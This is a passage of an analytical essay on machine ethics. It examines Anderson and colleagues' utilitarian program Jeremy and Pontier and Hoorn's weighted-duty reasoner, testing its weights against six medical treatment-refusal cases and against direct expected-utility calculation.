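Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, had reached a less favourable result for duties. He found hedonism less complex than consequentialism and deontology, which were in equivalent complexity classes. This need not contradict the first row of the table, where somebody has already decided whether each action is good or bad in itself. Applying a duty takes little computation after that, but the work needed to make the decision depends on the duty.

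### Jeremy, a program that adds up pleasure

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program that calculates utility directly. The program, named Jeremy after Bentham, follows the version of act utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and displeasure.

The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then roughly estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result will be for that person and how likely it is. Jeremy converts the first estimate to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, and the second to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action, and reports the action with the highest total, or several if they tie.

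With invented entries for the antibiotic case, the calculation could look like this:

| Action | Patient | Daughter | Nurse | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | −3.2 |
| Try again | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.7 |

Jeremy would recommend trying again. Unlike the weighted reasoner, it has a separate entry for each person. Its calculation also stays small as people are added. For example, five actions that affect 20 people require 100 multiplications.

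The user still has to list the actions, decide who is affected, and predict how each person will feel. Jeremy takes a single amount of pleasure, so the user has to combine its intensity and duration. Lander University's guide to Bentham's method also lists how long a person must wait for a pleasure and how likely it is to lead to further pleasures. Jeremy has no entry for either, so the user can only rate the decades of life that a cure might bring as "very pleasurable".

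The three levels of likelihood are also too coarse to represent small risks. If a drug has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a terrible reaction, the closest option is "not very likely", which Jeremy counts as 0.2. This overstates the risk by a factor of 2,000.

Anderson and colleagues, who had programmed the utilitarian calculation, thought utilitarianism could be made practical. They argued that a machine could follow it at least as well as a person with the same information, and perhaps better, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, treat people impartially and consider every action. They abandoned the theory because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which conflicts with ethicists' intuitions. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson added that theories based only on consequences can conflict with justice, because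 what people deserve depends on what they have already done. The team turned to duties for moral reasons and did not claim that the utilitarian calculation required too much computation.

### Other ways to save time

Using any three goals to compare 5 actions would take 15 multiplications, even if the goals had nothing to do with anyone's well-being. So the fact that a full utility calculation is sometimes impossible doesn't show that a robot should use autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence instead.

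A robot could also take a shortcut that still estimates utility, such as sampling possible futures. For each of its 5 actions, it could simulate 10,000 futures of ten steps each, choosing every outcome at random according to its probability. It would then simulate 500,000 steps instead of 577 billion futures, and its estimate of the patient's chance of survival would usually be within one percentage point of the result of a full calculation using the same probabilities. The robot would need a rule for choosing its later actions in the simulations, and it could overlook rare disasters. If an action has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a fatal outbreak on the ward, 10,000 samples will miss the outbreak about nine times out of ten.

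Looking three steps ahead instead of ten leaves only 3,375 futures. This shortcut misses slower effects, such as a patient who feels bullied and gradually stops asking for help. Satisficing, which Lucas and Comstock defend, means taking the first action that is good enough rather than searching for the best one. The robot can then skip the remaining actions, but it must still estimate the value of each one it examines.

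More computing time does not bring the weighted score closer to total utility, because its arithmetic is already exact. Any gap between the two comes from the beliefs, the weights or the choice of goals. By contrast, a sampler can use more time to reduce its error, and a robot that looks three steps ahead can use it to look four steps ahead.

The complexity results limit every shortcut, including the duties. Stenseke discusses a kindergarten manager who has more children than babysitters and must decide which children to watch while the others go on changing unobserved. A hospital ward with too few nurses has a similar problem. The general problem, known as the restless bandit, is intractable even to approximate. If someone could quickly fill in the weighted reasoner's beliefs for every such case, and its scores always led to a nearly optimal choice, the reasoner would be the kind of fast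 approximation that the proofs make so unlikely. So the more heavily Pontier and Hoorn rely on intractability, the less they can claim that the score is accurate in general. They could still claim that it works well in some familiar class of cases, but they would need evidence about those cases.

People can also respond to intractability by giving up the aim. *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* argues that deciding which long-term risks to prevent may require calculations that finite agents like us cannot do, and that longtermist effective altruism may therefore fail to guide action. Pontier and Hoorn want to keep the aim and replace only the calculation, so they have to show that the replacement still serves that aim.

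### Forecasts inside the beliefs

The weighted reasoner does little forecasting because the people who supply its facilitation beliefs have already done it. For example, Pontier and Hoorn's value of −1 for non-maleficence if the robot accepts the refusal depended on a prediction that the infection would probably kill the patient.

Anderson and colleagues explain what such numbers mean in MedEthEx, their program for the same kind of dilemma. The highest value for non-maleficence means that the action will likely prevent severe harm. The lowest value for beneficence means that the *other* action would likely have improved the patient's quality of life significantly. Whoever enters either number must predict what will happen, and the second number requires a prediction about an action that the carer may never take.

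The predictions are easier than the ones a full utility calculation needs, because they concern one patient, mostly in the near future, and Pontier and Hoorn used only five levels. But a utilitarian program could accept the same limits and use one rough estimate of the patient's future well-being under each action, instead of the three numbers the weighted reasoner needs.

Autonomy requires less prediction than the other two goals, because a carer judges whether a refusal is autonomous mainly by the patient's present understanding and freedom from pressure. If the refusal is fully autonomous, the autonomy rule ensures that accepting it scores higher than trying again, when trying again has its usual autonomy belief of −0.5. The robot could therefore accept the refusal without predicting anything. This saves computation, but the saving comes from the rule, not the weighted sum. Someone still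 has to predict the likely consequences of refusing and explain them to the patient, because he has to understand them for his refusal to be autonomous.

Stenseke's analysis of rules shows the same pattern. A machine that stored a list of the right action for every possible situation could respond equally quickly however long the list was. But someone would have to fill in the list, and the machine would have to recognise which situation it was in. Rules move the work from the bedside to an earlier stage, where it may be worth doing once for thousands of similar patients. This is the best version of the computational argument, but it works only if someone did the earlier work with total utility in mind.

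### When aiming at utility produces less of it

Anderson and colleagues used the case of killing one person to save five as an objection to utilitarianism, whereas Pontier and Hoorn used it to defend duties on utilitarian grounds. Killing the one leaves four more people alive, so it appears to maximise utility. But they suggested that humans may be unable to favour killing in this case without also becoming more accepting of it in others. If so, a person without the intuition that such a killing is wrong would probably leave the world with less utility.

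This claim is about effects on people's well-being, so agreement between the two theories' verdicts would not establish it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers can often "consequentialize" a theory of duty by ranking outcomes in a way that gives the same or nearly the same verdicts. For example, the ranking could place any future in which I kill someone below one in which five people die of other causes. The theories would then agree, but the ranking would no longer measure total well-being.

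Pontier and Hoorn do not estimate how much harm a willingness to kill would do, though it would have to be considerable to outweigh the lives saved. If the killer correctly judges that killing one person will save five, four lives are saved on balance. If he is mistaken, because the five would have survived anyway or will die regardless, one life is lost. Counting only these lives, the willingness to kill does more harm than good if more than four out of five such killings are mistakes. If mistakes are less common, it does more harm than good only if it leads to enough deaths in other situations where killing has begun to seem acceptable.

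The weighted reasoner also might not match the intuition that Pontier and Hoorn defend. Suppose that killing the one gets −1 for autonomy and doing nothing gets 0. For non-maleficence, one death counts as −0.2 and five as −1, since allowed harm counts too. If beneficence is 1 for saving the five and −1 for doing nothing, killing gets a weighted total of −1 − 0.148 + 0.52 = −0.63 and doing nothing gets −0.74 − 0.52 = −1.26, so the program would kill the one. It would do nothing if beneficence were 0 for both actions, so the answer depends on the values someone assigns. A prohibition on killing usually treats causing a death as worse than allowing one, and Pontier and Hoorn's version of non-maleficence doesn't preserve that distinction.

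In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare developed a fuller account of how moral rules can serve utility. He distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as keeping promises and not killing, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles to adopt and what to do when principles conflict. They should adopt the principles whose general acceptance would do the most good, given what people are actually like.

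Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge, unlimited speed of thought and no bias towards itself, which would need only critical thinking. Someone at the other extreme has such severe human weaknesses that they can't think critically at all and must rely on principles they get from others. Real people are in between. They often lack the time and information to calculate, and they are good at persuading themselves that an exception in their own favour is for the best.

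*Commonsense Good, Creative Good*, a forum post about effective altruism, recommends a similar approach in everyday life. Someone might give up animal products after thinking hard about the consequences, but should still review restaurants as an ordinary customer and give friends honest health advice, even if other advice would lead them to eat less meat. One commenter suggests that people who use consequentialist analysis for a few big decisions should then check their reasoning by working out why the result also makes sense in ordinary moral terms.

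Bernard Williams objected in 1985 that one person can't combine Hare's two levels of moral thinking. Someone deeply committed to honesty sees lying as wrong in itself. Her commitment may weaken if she starts to regard it as a means of producing utility, or it may be so strong that she can't regard it that way. Hare replied that people can do the two kinds of thinking at different times. Someone may understand, when calm, why it is good to have a strong aversion to lying, and still feel that aversion when tempted to lie.

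Hare's reply seems plausible for many everyday principles, though perhaps less so for love and friendship. *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* instead disputes that rules have any advantage. It argues that, once actions people take together are properly counted, everyone conforming to act utilitarianism could not produce a worse outcome than everyone following the best rules. But that argument concerns people who succeed in doing what the theory requires, while Pontier and Hoorn, like Hare, are worried about people who try and fail.

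Robots may fail for different reasons than humans do. A program has no commitments that reflection could weaken, so Williams's objection hardly applies to it. Many of the human weaknesses that make Hare's intuitive level necessary don't apply either. A programmer could allow a robot to kill in one precisely defined situation without making it more likely to kill in others. Pontier and Hoorn also expect machines to be more impartial than humans, which would remove one of Hare's main reasons for distrusting direct calculation.

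The remaining reasons are the robot's limited time and information, which the first argument already covers, and the way people would react to the robot. If patients knew that a hospital robot might sacrifice one of them to save five others, they might stay away, and some would die as a result. That would be a utilitarian reason to give the robot a firm rule, even if it calculated utility perfectly.

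Hare's theory also requires someone to do the critical thinking. For the weighted reasoner, this would mean comparing sets of duties and weights by how much well-being each produced across many patients, then giving the robot the best set. Pontier and Hoorn instead took the order of the weights from a consensus in medical ethics. Their program therefore has an intuitive level, but nobody has chosen its principles by their effect on total utility.

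## Six medical test cases and what they show about the weights

Pontier and Hoorn tested their program on six short cases in which a patient refuses treatment, comparing its choices with the judgments of medical ethicists. In each case, the carer can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final, but cannot force treatment. The program chose the ethicists' answer every time, but many other weights would have produced the same answers.

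### The cases and their scores

Cases 1 and 2 are the two versions of the antibiotic case. The patient refuses the antibiotic out of irrational fear in Case 1 and for religious reasons in Case 2. The patient in Case 3 also refuses for religious reasons, but the antibiotic would only prevent complications that are unlikely to be severe.

In case 4, a patient has a virus that must run its course. A medicine could relieve some of his symptoms, but he refuses it because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The experts would accept his refusal, because the medicine could not do enough good to justify trying to change his mind.

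In case 5, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would let him live a few months longer, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he does not have cancer. In case 6, a man has a very large noncancerous growth on his face that has harmed his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he thinks being an outcast is his fate, and his doctor believes that depression is the underlying cause. The experts would try again to persuade both men to accept treatment.

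The table lists the beliefs in the order autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence. The scores use the published weights of 1, 0.74 and 0.52, and the autonomy rule adds 2 points to the score for accepting the refusal in cases 2 and 3. Where Pontier and Hoorn printed a different score, it appears in brackets.

| Case | Beliefs for trying again | Beliefs for accepting | Score for trying again | Score for accepting | Expert verdict |
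|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrational fear, fatal infection | −0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, −1, −1 | 0.76 | −0.76 (−0.8) | Try again |
| 2. Religious refusal, fatal infection | −0.5, 1, 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 0.76 | 1.74 (1.70) | Accept |
| 3. Religious refusal, mild complications | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.13 | 2.37 | Accept |
| 4. False rumours, minor symptoms | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.24 (−0.26) | 0.24 (0.26) | Accept |
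| 5. Denial of cancer, a few months of life | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.13 | −0.13 | Try again |
| 6. Resignation, growth on the face | −0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, −1 | 0.02 (0.04) | −0.02 (−0.04) | Try again |

The printed scores differ from the calculated ones by at most 0.04, and none of the differences changes the choice. In the two antibiotic cases, the differences look like rounding to one decimal place. Rounding can't explain the differences in cases 4 and 6, because beneficence would need a weight of 0.48 in case 4 and 0.54 in case 6 to produce the printed scores.

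A program that always accepted the patient's refusal would match three of the six verdicts, and so would one that always tried again. But several cases form close pairs, which makes the test more informative than its size suggests. Cases 4 and 5 differ only in their beliefs about non-maleficence, and the experts give opposite answers. Cases 4 and 6 differ only in how much benefit is at stake, and cases 1 and 2 only in how autonomous the refusal is. A program that ignored any one of the three goals would therefore get at least one case wrong.

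The scores in Case 6 are very close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* warns that coercing a patient can damage trust that later care depends on. Persuasion is milder, but it could also damage trust. If this possible damage lowered the beneficence belief for trying again from 1 to 0.9, trying again would score −0.03, slightly less than accepting, and the program would leave the man with the growth.

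### Two verdicts that no fixed weights can satisfy

The beliefs in the table also determine which other weights would have matched the experts, although Pontier and Hoorn did not publish this calculation. Keep the weight of autonomy at 1, and let *n* be the weight of non-maleficence and *b* the weight of beneficence. In case 5, trying again wins if

−0.5 + 0.5*n* + 0.5*b* > 0.5 − 0.5*n* − 0.5*b*

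which simplifies to *n* + *b* > 1. The same algebra gives a condition for each of the other cases:

| Case | Expert verdict | Condition without the autonomy rule | Condition with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try again | *n* + *b* > 0.5 | the same |
| 2 | Accept | *n* + *b* < 0.75 | *n* + *b* < 1.75 |
| 3 | Accept | *n* + *b* < 1.5 | *n* + *b* < 3.5 |
| 4 | Accept | *b* < 1 | the same |
| 5 | Try again | *n* + *b* > 1 | the same |
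| 6 | Try again | *b* > 0.5 | the same |

Without the rule, *n* + *b* would have to be below 0.75 for the religious patient and above 1 for the man who denies his cancer, so no weights could satisfy both conditions.

The contradiction arises because a weighted sum that favours a trade must also favour the same trade at twice the size. Trying again with the cancer patient lowers autonomy by 1 point, from 0.5 to −0.5, and raises each of the other goals by 1 point. The experts think this is worth doing, so a weighted sum that matches their judgement must also favour giving up 2 points of autonomy to gain 2 points on each of the other goals. Trying again with the religious patient brings those gains and lowers autonomy by only 1.5 points, so the sum must favour it even more strongly, but the experts reject it.

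Anderson and colleagues had already written that linear weights cannot capture the relationships between these duties. The two conflicting cases come from the set they used to train MedEthEx, so the algebra confirms their claim for the values they assigned.

One possible fix is to treat pressing a fully autonomous believer as a worse intrusion than pressing a frightened man. Trying again in case 2 could then have an autonomy belief of −1 instead of −0.5, which would raise the limit on *n* + *b* from 0.75 to 1. That limit still conflicts with case 5.

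Changing the value for a refusal that is not fully autonomous works better. Pontier and Hoorn give 0.5 for accepting one. If accepting it were instead neutral for autonomy, with a belief of 0, weights of 0.35 for non-maleficence and 0.3 for beneficence would match all six verdicts without any extra rule. Suitable weights exist for any value from 0 to just below 0.25. Whether any weights can match all six verdicts therefore depends on how much credit a carer deserves for going along with a confused or frightened patient. The duty to respect autonomy concerns informed and uncoerced decisions, which is a reason to give little credit. But leaving a frightened man alone still respects his wishes, and a value of 0.5 credits the carer for that.

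The verdict in case 5 also depends on counting the same loss twice. The cancer patient's earlier death counts as a harm, and losing the chance of a longer life counts as a failure of beneficence, but both refer to the same few months. If those months counted only as a harm, trying again would score −0.13 and accepting the refusal would score 0.13, so the program would accept it. It would also accept the refusal if the months counted only under beneficence.

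A sum of well-being would count each month of life once, so coding a loss twice makes the score a worse estimate of utility, though it may be a reasonable way to count how many duties a carer has breached. Counting only the harm in both conflicting cases wouldn't remove the contradiction, because *n* would then have to be both below 0.75 and above 1.

### How little the cases say about the ranking

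With the autonomy rule, all six verdicts fit if *n* + *b* is between 1 and 1.75 and *b* is between 0.5 and 1. The published weights meet these conditions, and so do weights that rank the goals differently:

| Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Order of the goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.52 | autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | autonomy, then the other two equally |
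| 1.1 | 0.6 | non-maleficence, autonomy, beneficence |

Someone who picked both weights at random between 0 and 1 would match all six verdicts about 34 per cent of the time. In about two-thirds of those successes, beneficence would have more weight than non-maleficence, the reverse of the published order.

The cases allow so much freedom in choosing the weights because none of them tests non-maleficence on its own. The belief for non-maleficence equals the belief for beneficence in cases 1, 2, 3 and 5, and is 0 in cases 4 and 6. The weight of non-maleficence could therefore be anything from just above 0 to just below 1.25, as long as the weight of beneficence changed to compensate.

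Anderson and colleagues identify 18 possible cases of this kind. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not. Accepting it may lead to no preventable harm, some harm or severe harm, and the patient may miss out on no improvement in quality of life, some improvement or a great deal. Pontier and Hoorn tested six of these cases. The other twelve have no separate expert verdicts, but one can compare the program's choices with the consensus that Pontier and Hoorn used to rank the goals. Under that consensus, a carer should challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous if it leads to any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

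With the published weights and the autonomy rule, the program matches the consensus in 17 of the 18 cases. It fails when a refusal is less than fully autonomous and would lead to some harm but no loss of benefit. For example, a confused patient might refuse a wrist support and risk a sprain that would heal completely within a few weeks. Accepting the refusal scores 0.5 − 0.37 = 0.13 and trying again scores −0.13, so the program accepts it. The consensus is that a carer should challenge it.

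The formula gets this case right only if the weight of non-maleficence is above 1, which is more than the weight of autonomy. Weights of 1.1 for non-maleficence and 0.6 for beneficence would match the consensus in all 18 cases. The formula therefore fits the consensus only when non-maleficence has the largest weight, although Pontier and Hoorn concluded from the same consensus that autonomy comes first. Both can hold because the autonomy rule already protects every fully autonomous patient. The weight of autonomy then matters mainly for the other patients, and for them the consensus is that avoiding even a modest harm comes first.

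### The cliff at full autonomy

With the published weights, accepting the religious patient's refusal scores higher than trying again only if it gets a bonus of more than 1.02, and the rule gives it 2. But if a carer slightly doubts the man's autonomy and enters 0.99 instead of 1, the bonus disappears. The score for accepting then falls from 1.74 to −0.27, while trying again still scores 0.76, so the robot goes back to persuade him.

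A carer might also share Pontier and Hoorn's larger doubt, about pressure from a religious leader, and enter 0.5. The beliefs would then be identical to those in case 1, so the program would treat a devout man the same as one who thinks that every medicine will kill him.

Ordinary patients may rarely qualify for the bonus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophical theories of autonomy are typically so demanding that they count far too many decisions as non-autonomous. Clinicians instead assess decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular medical decision. On most accounts, a patient must be able to express a choice, understand the facts, appreciate what they mean for their own life, and reason about them. The man in case 5 seems to lack appreciation, since he doesn't believe that the evidence of cancer applies to him. Whether every decision made with capacity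 is also autonomous is an open question.

The law also has a sharp cutoff. A patient with capacity can refuse treatment, while someone else, usually a relative, decides for a patient without it. But many Western legal systems presume that adults have capacity, so most people start above the cutoff. By contrast, Pontier and Hoorn set theirs at the top of the scale, so a patient needs a perfect score to get the bonus. Starting the bonus at 0.8 would protect more patients, but a hundredth of a point could still change the program's decision, and someone would have to justify choosing 0.8.

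Buchanan and Brock themselves favour a sliding scale, on which a patient needs a higher level of competence to make a more dangerous choice. The weighted sum contains something similar. Suppose that non-maleficence and beneficence have equal stakes, *s*, so that trying again has a belief of *s* for each and accepting has −*s*. Without the autonomy rule, and with trying again at its usual −0.5 for autonomy, the program accepts a refusal if

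autonomy belief > 2.52*s* − 0.5

An autonomy belief of 0.14 is enough when the stakes are 0.25, but the belief must exceed 0.76 when the stakes are 0.5. Once the stakes exceed about 0.6, the required belief is higher than 1, which no patient can reach.

On Buchanan and Brock's scale, patients need better understanding and reasoning as the danger increases, but they can still meet the highest standard and have the final say. The weighted sum instead keeps raising the standard until nobody can meet it. The autonomy rule restores the patient's final say, but only at the top of the scale. *Deciding for Others* also treats how to test for competence, and who should judge it, as separate questions. The program leaves both to whoever enters the autonomy belief.

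Pontier and Hoorn saw another problem with case 2. If a fully autonomous patient asks for euthanasia, the beliefs are the same as for the religious patient, so the program would accept the request by 1.74 to 0.76, even though active euthanasia is illegal in many countries. The formula counts allowed harm as well as caused harm, so it cannot distinguish ending a life from accepting a refusal of treatment.

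Countries that permit assisted dying usually require hopeless suffering, and a patient suffering in this way is not fully autonomous by the program's definition. If the autonomy belief for accepting such a patient's request falls to 0.5, the beliefs match case 1 and the program tries to change the patient's mind. It would therefore grant a request to die from a patient free of pain but resist one from a patient who meets the legal requirement.

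Pontier and Hoorn suggest that allowing euthanasia might not count as maleficence when suffering is hopeless. If the non-maleficence belief is set to 0 for both actions, the other beliefs match those in case 6, and the program still chooses to argue with the patient, scoring that action 0.02 and accepting the request −0.02. It would accept the request only if the carer also judged dying a smaller loss to the patient's welfare.

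### Compensation and vetoes

In a weighted sum, a gain on one goal can compensate for a loss on another. With the published weights, a gain of 0.5 points in non-maleficence offsets a loss of 0.37 points in autonomy, and this ratio is the same whether the patient risks a headache or death.

A veto doesn't allow this kind of exchange. If a hospital forbids its robots to pressure a fully autonomous patient, no expected benefit can justify trying again. A threshold makes a consideration count only once it is serious enough. For example, the consensus ignores violations of beneficence that are not severe. A weighted sum has no such threshold, so even the minor symptoms in case 4 add 0.26 to the score for trying again, and a modest harm would be enough to change the decision.

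Under a lexical order, the robot first compares the actions on autonomy, looks at non-maleficence only if they tie, and looks at beneficence only if they tie again. It would accept the refusal in all six cases, because accepting always has the higher autonomy belief, and so would match only three of the experts' verdicts. The experts instead weigh a doubtful refusal against the patient's welfare, but treat a fully autonomous one as final.

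Giving fully autonomous patients a veto and using a weighted sum for everyone else would produce the same pattern without an arbitrary bonus. Pontier and Hoorn's rule approximates this veto by adding a bonus that the other goals usually can't outweigh. Lowering the weights of those goals can have the same effect. In the repair that gave 0 for accepting a doubtful refusal, non-maleficence and beneficence had a combined weight of 0.65. Trying again could gain at most 1.3 points on those two goals, less than the 1.5 points it loses on autonomy when the refusal is fully autonomous.

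Both methods work only because no belief can exceed 1. A patient with a dangerous infectious disease might competently refuse isolation and expose fifty people. If the scale let danger to fifty people count fifty times as much as danger to one, their welfare would outweigh the bonus, whereas a true veto would still let him go home. Beauchamp and Childress accept forcible quarantine, so they would find an unlimited veto too strong. Act utilitarians would object to any veto, since enough well-being must override a refusal.

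The bonus is also hard to understand as an estimate of utility, because it would mean that the last hundredth of a point of autonomy adds more to total well-being than the patient's death takes away. The bonus makes more sense as protection for the patient's right to decide, which is how the experts justify their verdict.

Others defend the same right without relying on religion. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* says that a patient who would rather die soon than have both legs amputated may refuse the operation, just as a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. On this view, competent adults are also free to make poor investments, because forcing people to act in their own best interest denies their right to autonomy.

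In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, Culver and Gert (1990) argue that it is morally justified to overrule some patients who are entirely competent to refuse, at least on many standard definitions of competence. They also argue that incompetence alone does not justify overruling someone. Overruling a patient goes much further than trying again to persuade him. If Culver and Gert are right, even an ideal set of moral rules would sometimes let a patient's welfare outweigh a competent refusal, and a program that never did so would be too rigid.

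Pontier and Hoorn suggest, more tentatively, that the program might still count as a model of human moral reasoning without the autonomy rule, because most laypeople might question a refusal of life-saving medicine. Some doctors may also want to press the patient and hold back only because of professional guidelines. METHAD, a later clinical program by Meier and colleagues, also had trouble with refusals by competent patients, so the difficulty is not unique to these weights.

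### When it is legitimate to add

Multi-attribute utility theory is a method for choosing between options that serve several aims. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* when someone may score each aim separately and add the scores. The main requirement is that the aims are independent in a particular sense.

If the outcomes are certain, adding separate scores for each aim can represent a person's preferences only if the trade-off between any two aims does not depend on the level of the others. Suppose a carer would accept a slightly higher risk of bruising to improve a patient's mobility. She must then accept the same exchange whether or not the patient had a free choice.

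The condition is stricter if the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there are two gambles, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, heads means the patient recovers and has his wishes respected, and tails means neither happens. In the second, heads means he recovers against his wishes, and tails means he stays ill with his wishes respected. Each gamble gives him an even chance of recovery and an even chance of respect, so the two must get the same additive score.

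Many people would prefer one gamble to the other. Someone who thinks an unwanted cure is worth little will prefer the first, which never produces one. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome will prefer the second, because it guarantees the patient at least one of the two goods. Both preferences are reasonable, but neither is consistent with a weighted sum of the goals.

If taking the drug would make the rest of the religious patient's life miserable, the value of his survival depends on whether he agreed to the treatment. A carer could include that effect in the beneficence belief, but Pontier and Hoorn set the beneficence of trying again to 1 for both the frightened man and the believer, as if the drug would benefit them equally. If the carer instead thought that treatment would bring the believer no net improvement in his quality of life and entered 0 for beneficence on both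 actions, accepting his refusal would win by 0.26 to 0.24 without the autonomy rule. In that case, the rule would have been making up for a mistaken belief about his welfare.

The autonomy rule is compatible with the additive method, which does not require every scale to be a straight line. The rule amounts to an autonomy scale that rises steadily to 0.99 and then jumps to 3. The total is still a sum and still requires the independence condition. The six cases cannot test this condition. A test would need two cases with the same trade-off between two goals but different levels of the third, with both actions in each case sharing that level. In the table, the two actions share a level only in cases 4 and 6, where non-maleficence is 0 for both.

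Pontier and colleagues later introduced a multiplication, but it only limits how far one component of autonomy can compensate for another. The resulting autonomy value still goes into a weighted sum, where enough benefit can outweigh it.

### What six matching verdicts can show

Agreement with the experts would be stronger evidence if Pontier and Hoorn had fixed the weights on some cases and then tested them on others. They report no such division. The beneficence weight of 0.52 is just above the 0.5 that case 6 requires, as one might expect if someone had adjusted it to fit.

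The order of the weights is not independent of the cases either. Cases 2, 4, 5 and 6 are the four that Anderson and colleagues used to train MedEthEx. Pontier and Hoorn later ranked the goals using a consensus that matches, almost word for word, the rule MedEthEx learned from those cases. So they tested the ranking partly on the cases it appears to come from.

The beliefs in these four cases seem to come from Anderson and colleagues. Pontier and Hoorn credit Buchanan and Brock, but every belief is exactly half the value that Anderson and colleagues assigned on their scale from −2 to 2. Anderson and colleagues based the correct answers on the intuitions of Buchanan and Brock and of the ethicist on their own project.

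The same judgment can determine both the belief and the verdict. The experts would accept the refusal in case 4 because little good is at stake, and try again in case 6 because the surgery could vastly improve the man's life. The beliefs in these cases differ only in the benefit, which is 0.5 in case 4 and 1 in case 6. Whoever entered those numbers had already made the comparison on which the verdicts depend. A better test would have people assign the beliefs without knowing the verdicts and check whether different people chose similar numbers.

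Some of the verdicts are also questionable. A valid refusal normally requires the patient to understand the relevant information, but a rumour has misled the man in case 4. Correcting it might take a minute and help him the next time he needs the medicine. The experts may be right that his doctor shouldn't press him, but the program has only two actions available, so it cannot distinguish pressing him from telling him the truth.

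Pontier and colleagues later described the six as "actual medical cases", although the published versions are brief sketches that leave out what happened to the patients afterwards. They also conceded that reproducing known answers doesn't establish that a system has empirical value. For better evidence, they asked 153 people how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in each of four scenarios. They fitted an extended version of the model to half the sample, and it predicted the other half's answers better than versions that used only moral, rational or emotional factors. This was a proper test on new data, but it measured what people thought they would do, so it can't show whether the medical weights lead to the right action.

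Pontier and Hoorn did not calculate the utility of either action in any of the six cases. The case descriptions contain phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely" for the probabilities, and almost nothing about the value of each outcome or the effects on other people.

In case 2, the expert verdict is that the carer should accept the refusal, although the patient will probably die, because he has the right to decide what happens to his body. This justification doesn't appeal to maximising well-being. Pontier and Hoorn do give one utilitarian reason for following such verdicts, which is that professionals who act on a shared code avoid conflict and unnecessary harm. An agreed code could have that benefit even if it gave the wrong answer for a particular patient.

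## Weighted duties compared with direct expected-utility maximisation

The six test cases do not include utilities, so invented cases are more useful for comparing the two methods. Whoever invents a case can set the utilities in advance and see where the weighted score differs from direct calculation.

### A small chance of disaster

In the first invented case, a doctor can give a patient one of two drugs. Drug A is certain to raise the patient's well-being by 10 units. Drug B has a 0.99 probability of raising it by 12 units and a 0.01 probability of causing a reaction that lowers it by 500 units.

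Expected utility of A = 1 × 10 = 10

Expected utility of B = 0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × (−500) = 6.88

Direct calculation favours A. The weighted reasoner instead takes facilitation beliefs as input, and Pontier and Hoorn do not specify whether a belief should describe the likeliest outcome or an average over all outcomes. Suppose a nurse considers only the likeliest outcome and uses a scale on which 20 units count as 1. For beneficence, she enters 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. She enters 0 for non-maleficence and autonomy, because B will probably do no harm and the patient doesn't mind which drug he gets. With the published weight of 0.52 for beneficence, A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.31, so the program picks B.

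A nurse who thinks of the worst outcome makes the opposite mistake. If she enters −1 for non-maleficence, B's score falls to −0.43. The score would be the same if the reaction affected only one patient in a million, although B's expected utility would then be almost 12.

Putting expected values into the beliefs fixes this. B's expected benefit is 11.88 units, or 0.594 on the nurse's scale, and its expected harm is 5 units, or −0.25. B then scores 0.594 × 0.52 − 0.25 × 0.74 = 0.12, and the program picks A. But the nurse has now done the expected-value part of the utilitarian calculation herself, and she has to do it before fitting the numbers to the scale. A loss of 500 units is far below −1, the bottom of the scale. If she first cuts it off at −1 and then multiplies by its probability of 0.01, the harm shrinks to −0.01 and the program picks B again, by 0.30 to 0.26.

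The two methods can disagree even when the expected values are correct, because the published weights make harm count about 1.4 times as much as benefit. If the reaction struck one patient in 300, B would have an expected utility of 10.3 and direct calculation would favour it. The program would still choose A, which would score 0.26 to B's 0.25. Many patients might welcome this caution, but it makes the score a biased estimate of total utility.

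### One patient or five

In the second invented case, a nurse has time to help either one patient, who would gain 10 units, or five others, who would gain 5 units each. The totals are 10 and 25, so direct calculation favours the five. Pontier and Hoorn give no rule for adding scores across people, and the program's answer depends on how someone fills the gap. On the same scale as before, with only beneficence at stake, three simple rules give these scores:

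| Rule | Help the one | Help the five |
|---|---|---|
| Score the typical gain of a person helped | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Score each person and add | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Score each person and average over all six | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Adding the patients' scores works badly with the autonomy rule, although it looks like the natural choice for a program meant to estimate a total. Suppose a fully autonomous patient asks a robot for his newspaper while another patient lies unconscious and will die without help. Fetching the newspaper fully respects the first patient's wishes, which earns 1 point plus the bonus of 2, while the second patient loses 1.26, for a total of 1.74. Saving the second patient earns 1.26, less 0.5 for making the first one wait, for a total of 0.76, so the robot fetches the newspaper. These are the scores from the case of the religious patient with the fatal infection, where the same man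 received both the benefit and the harm of having his way. The bonus makes some sense there, but it can't simply be carried over to choices between people.

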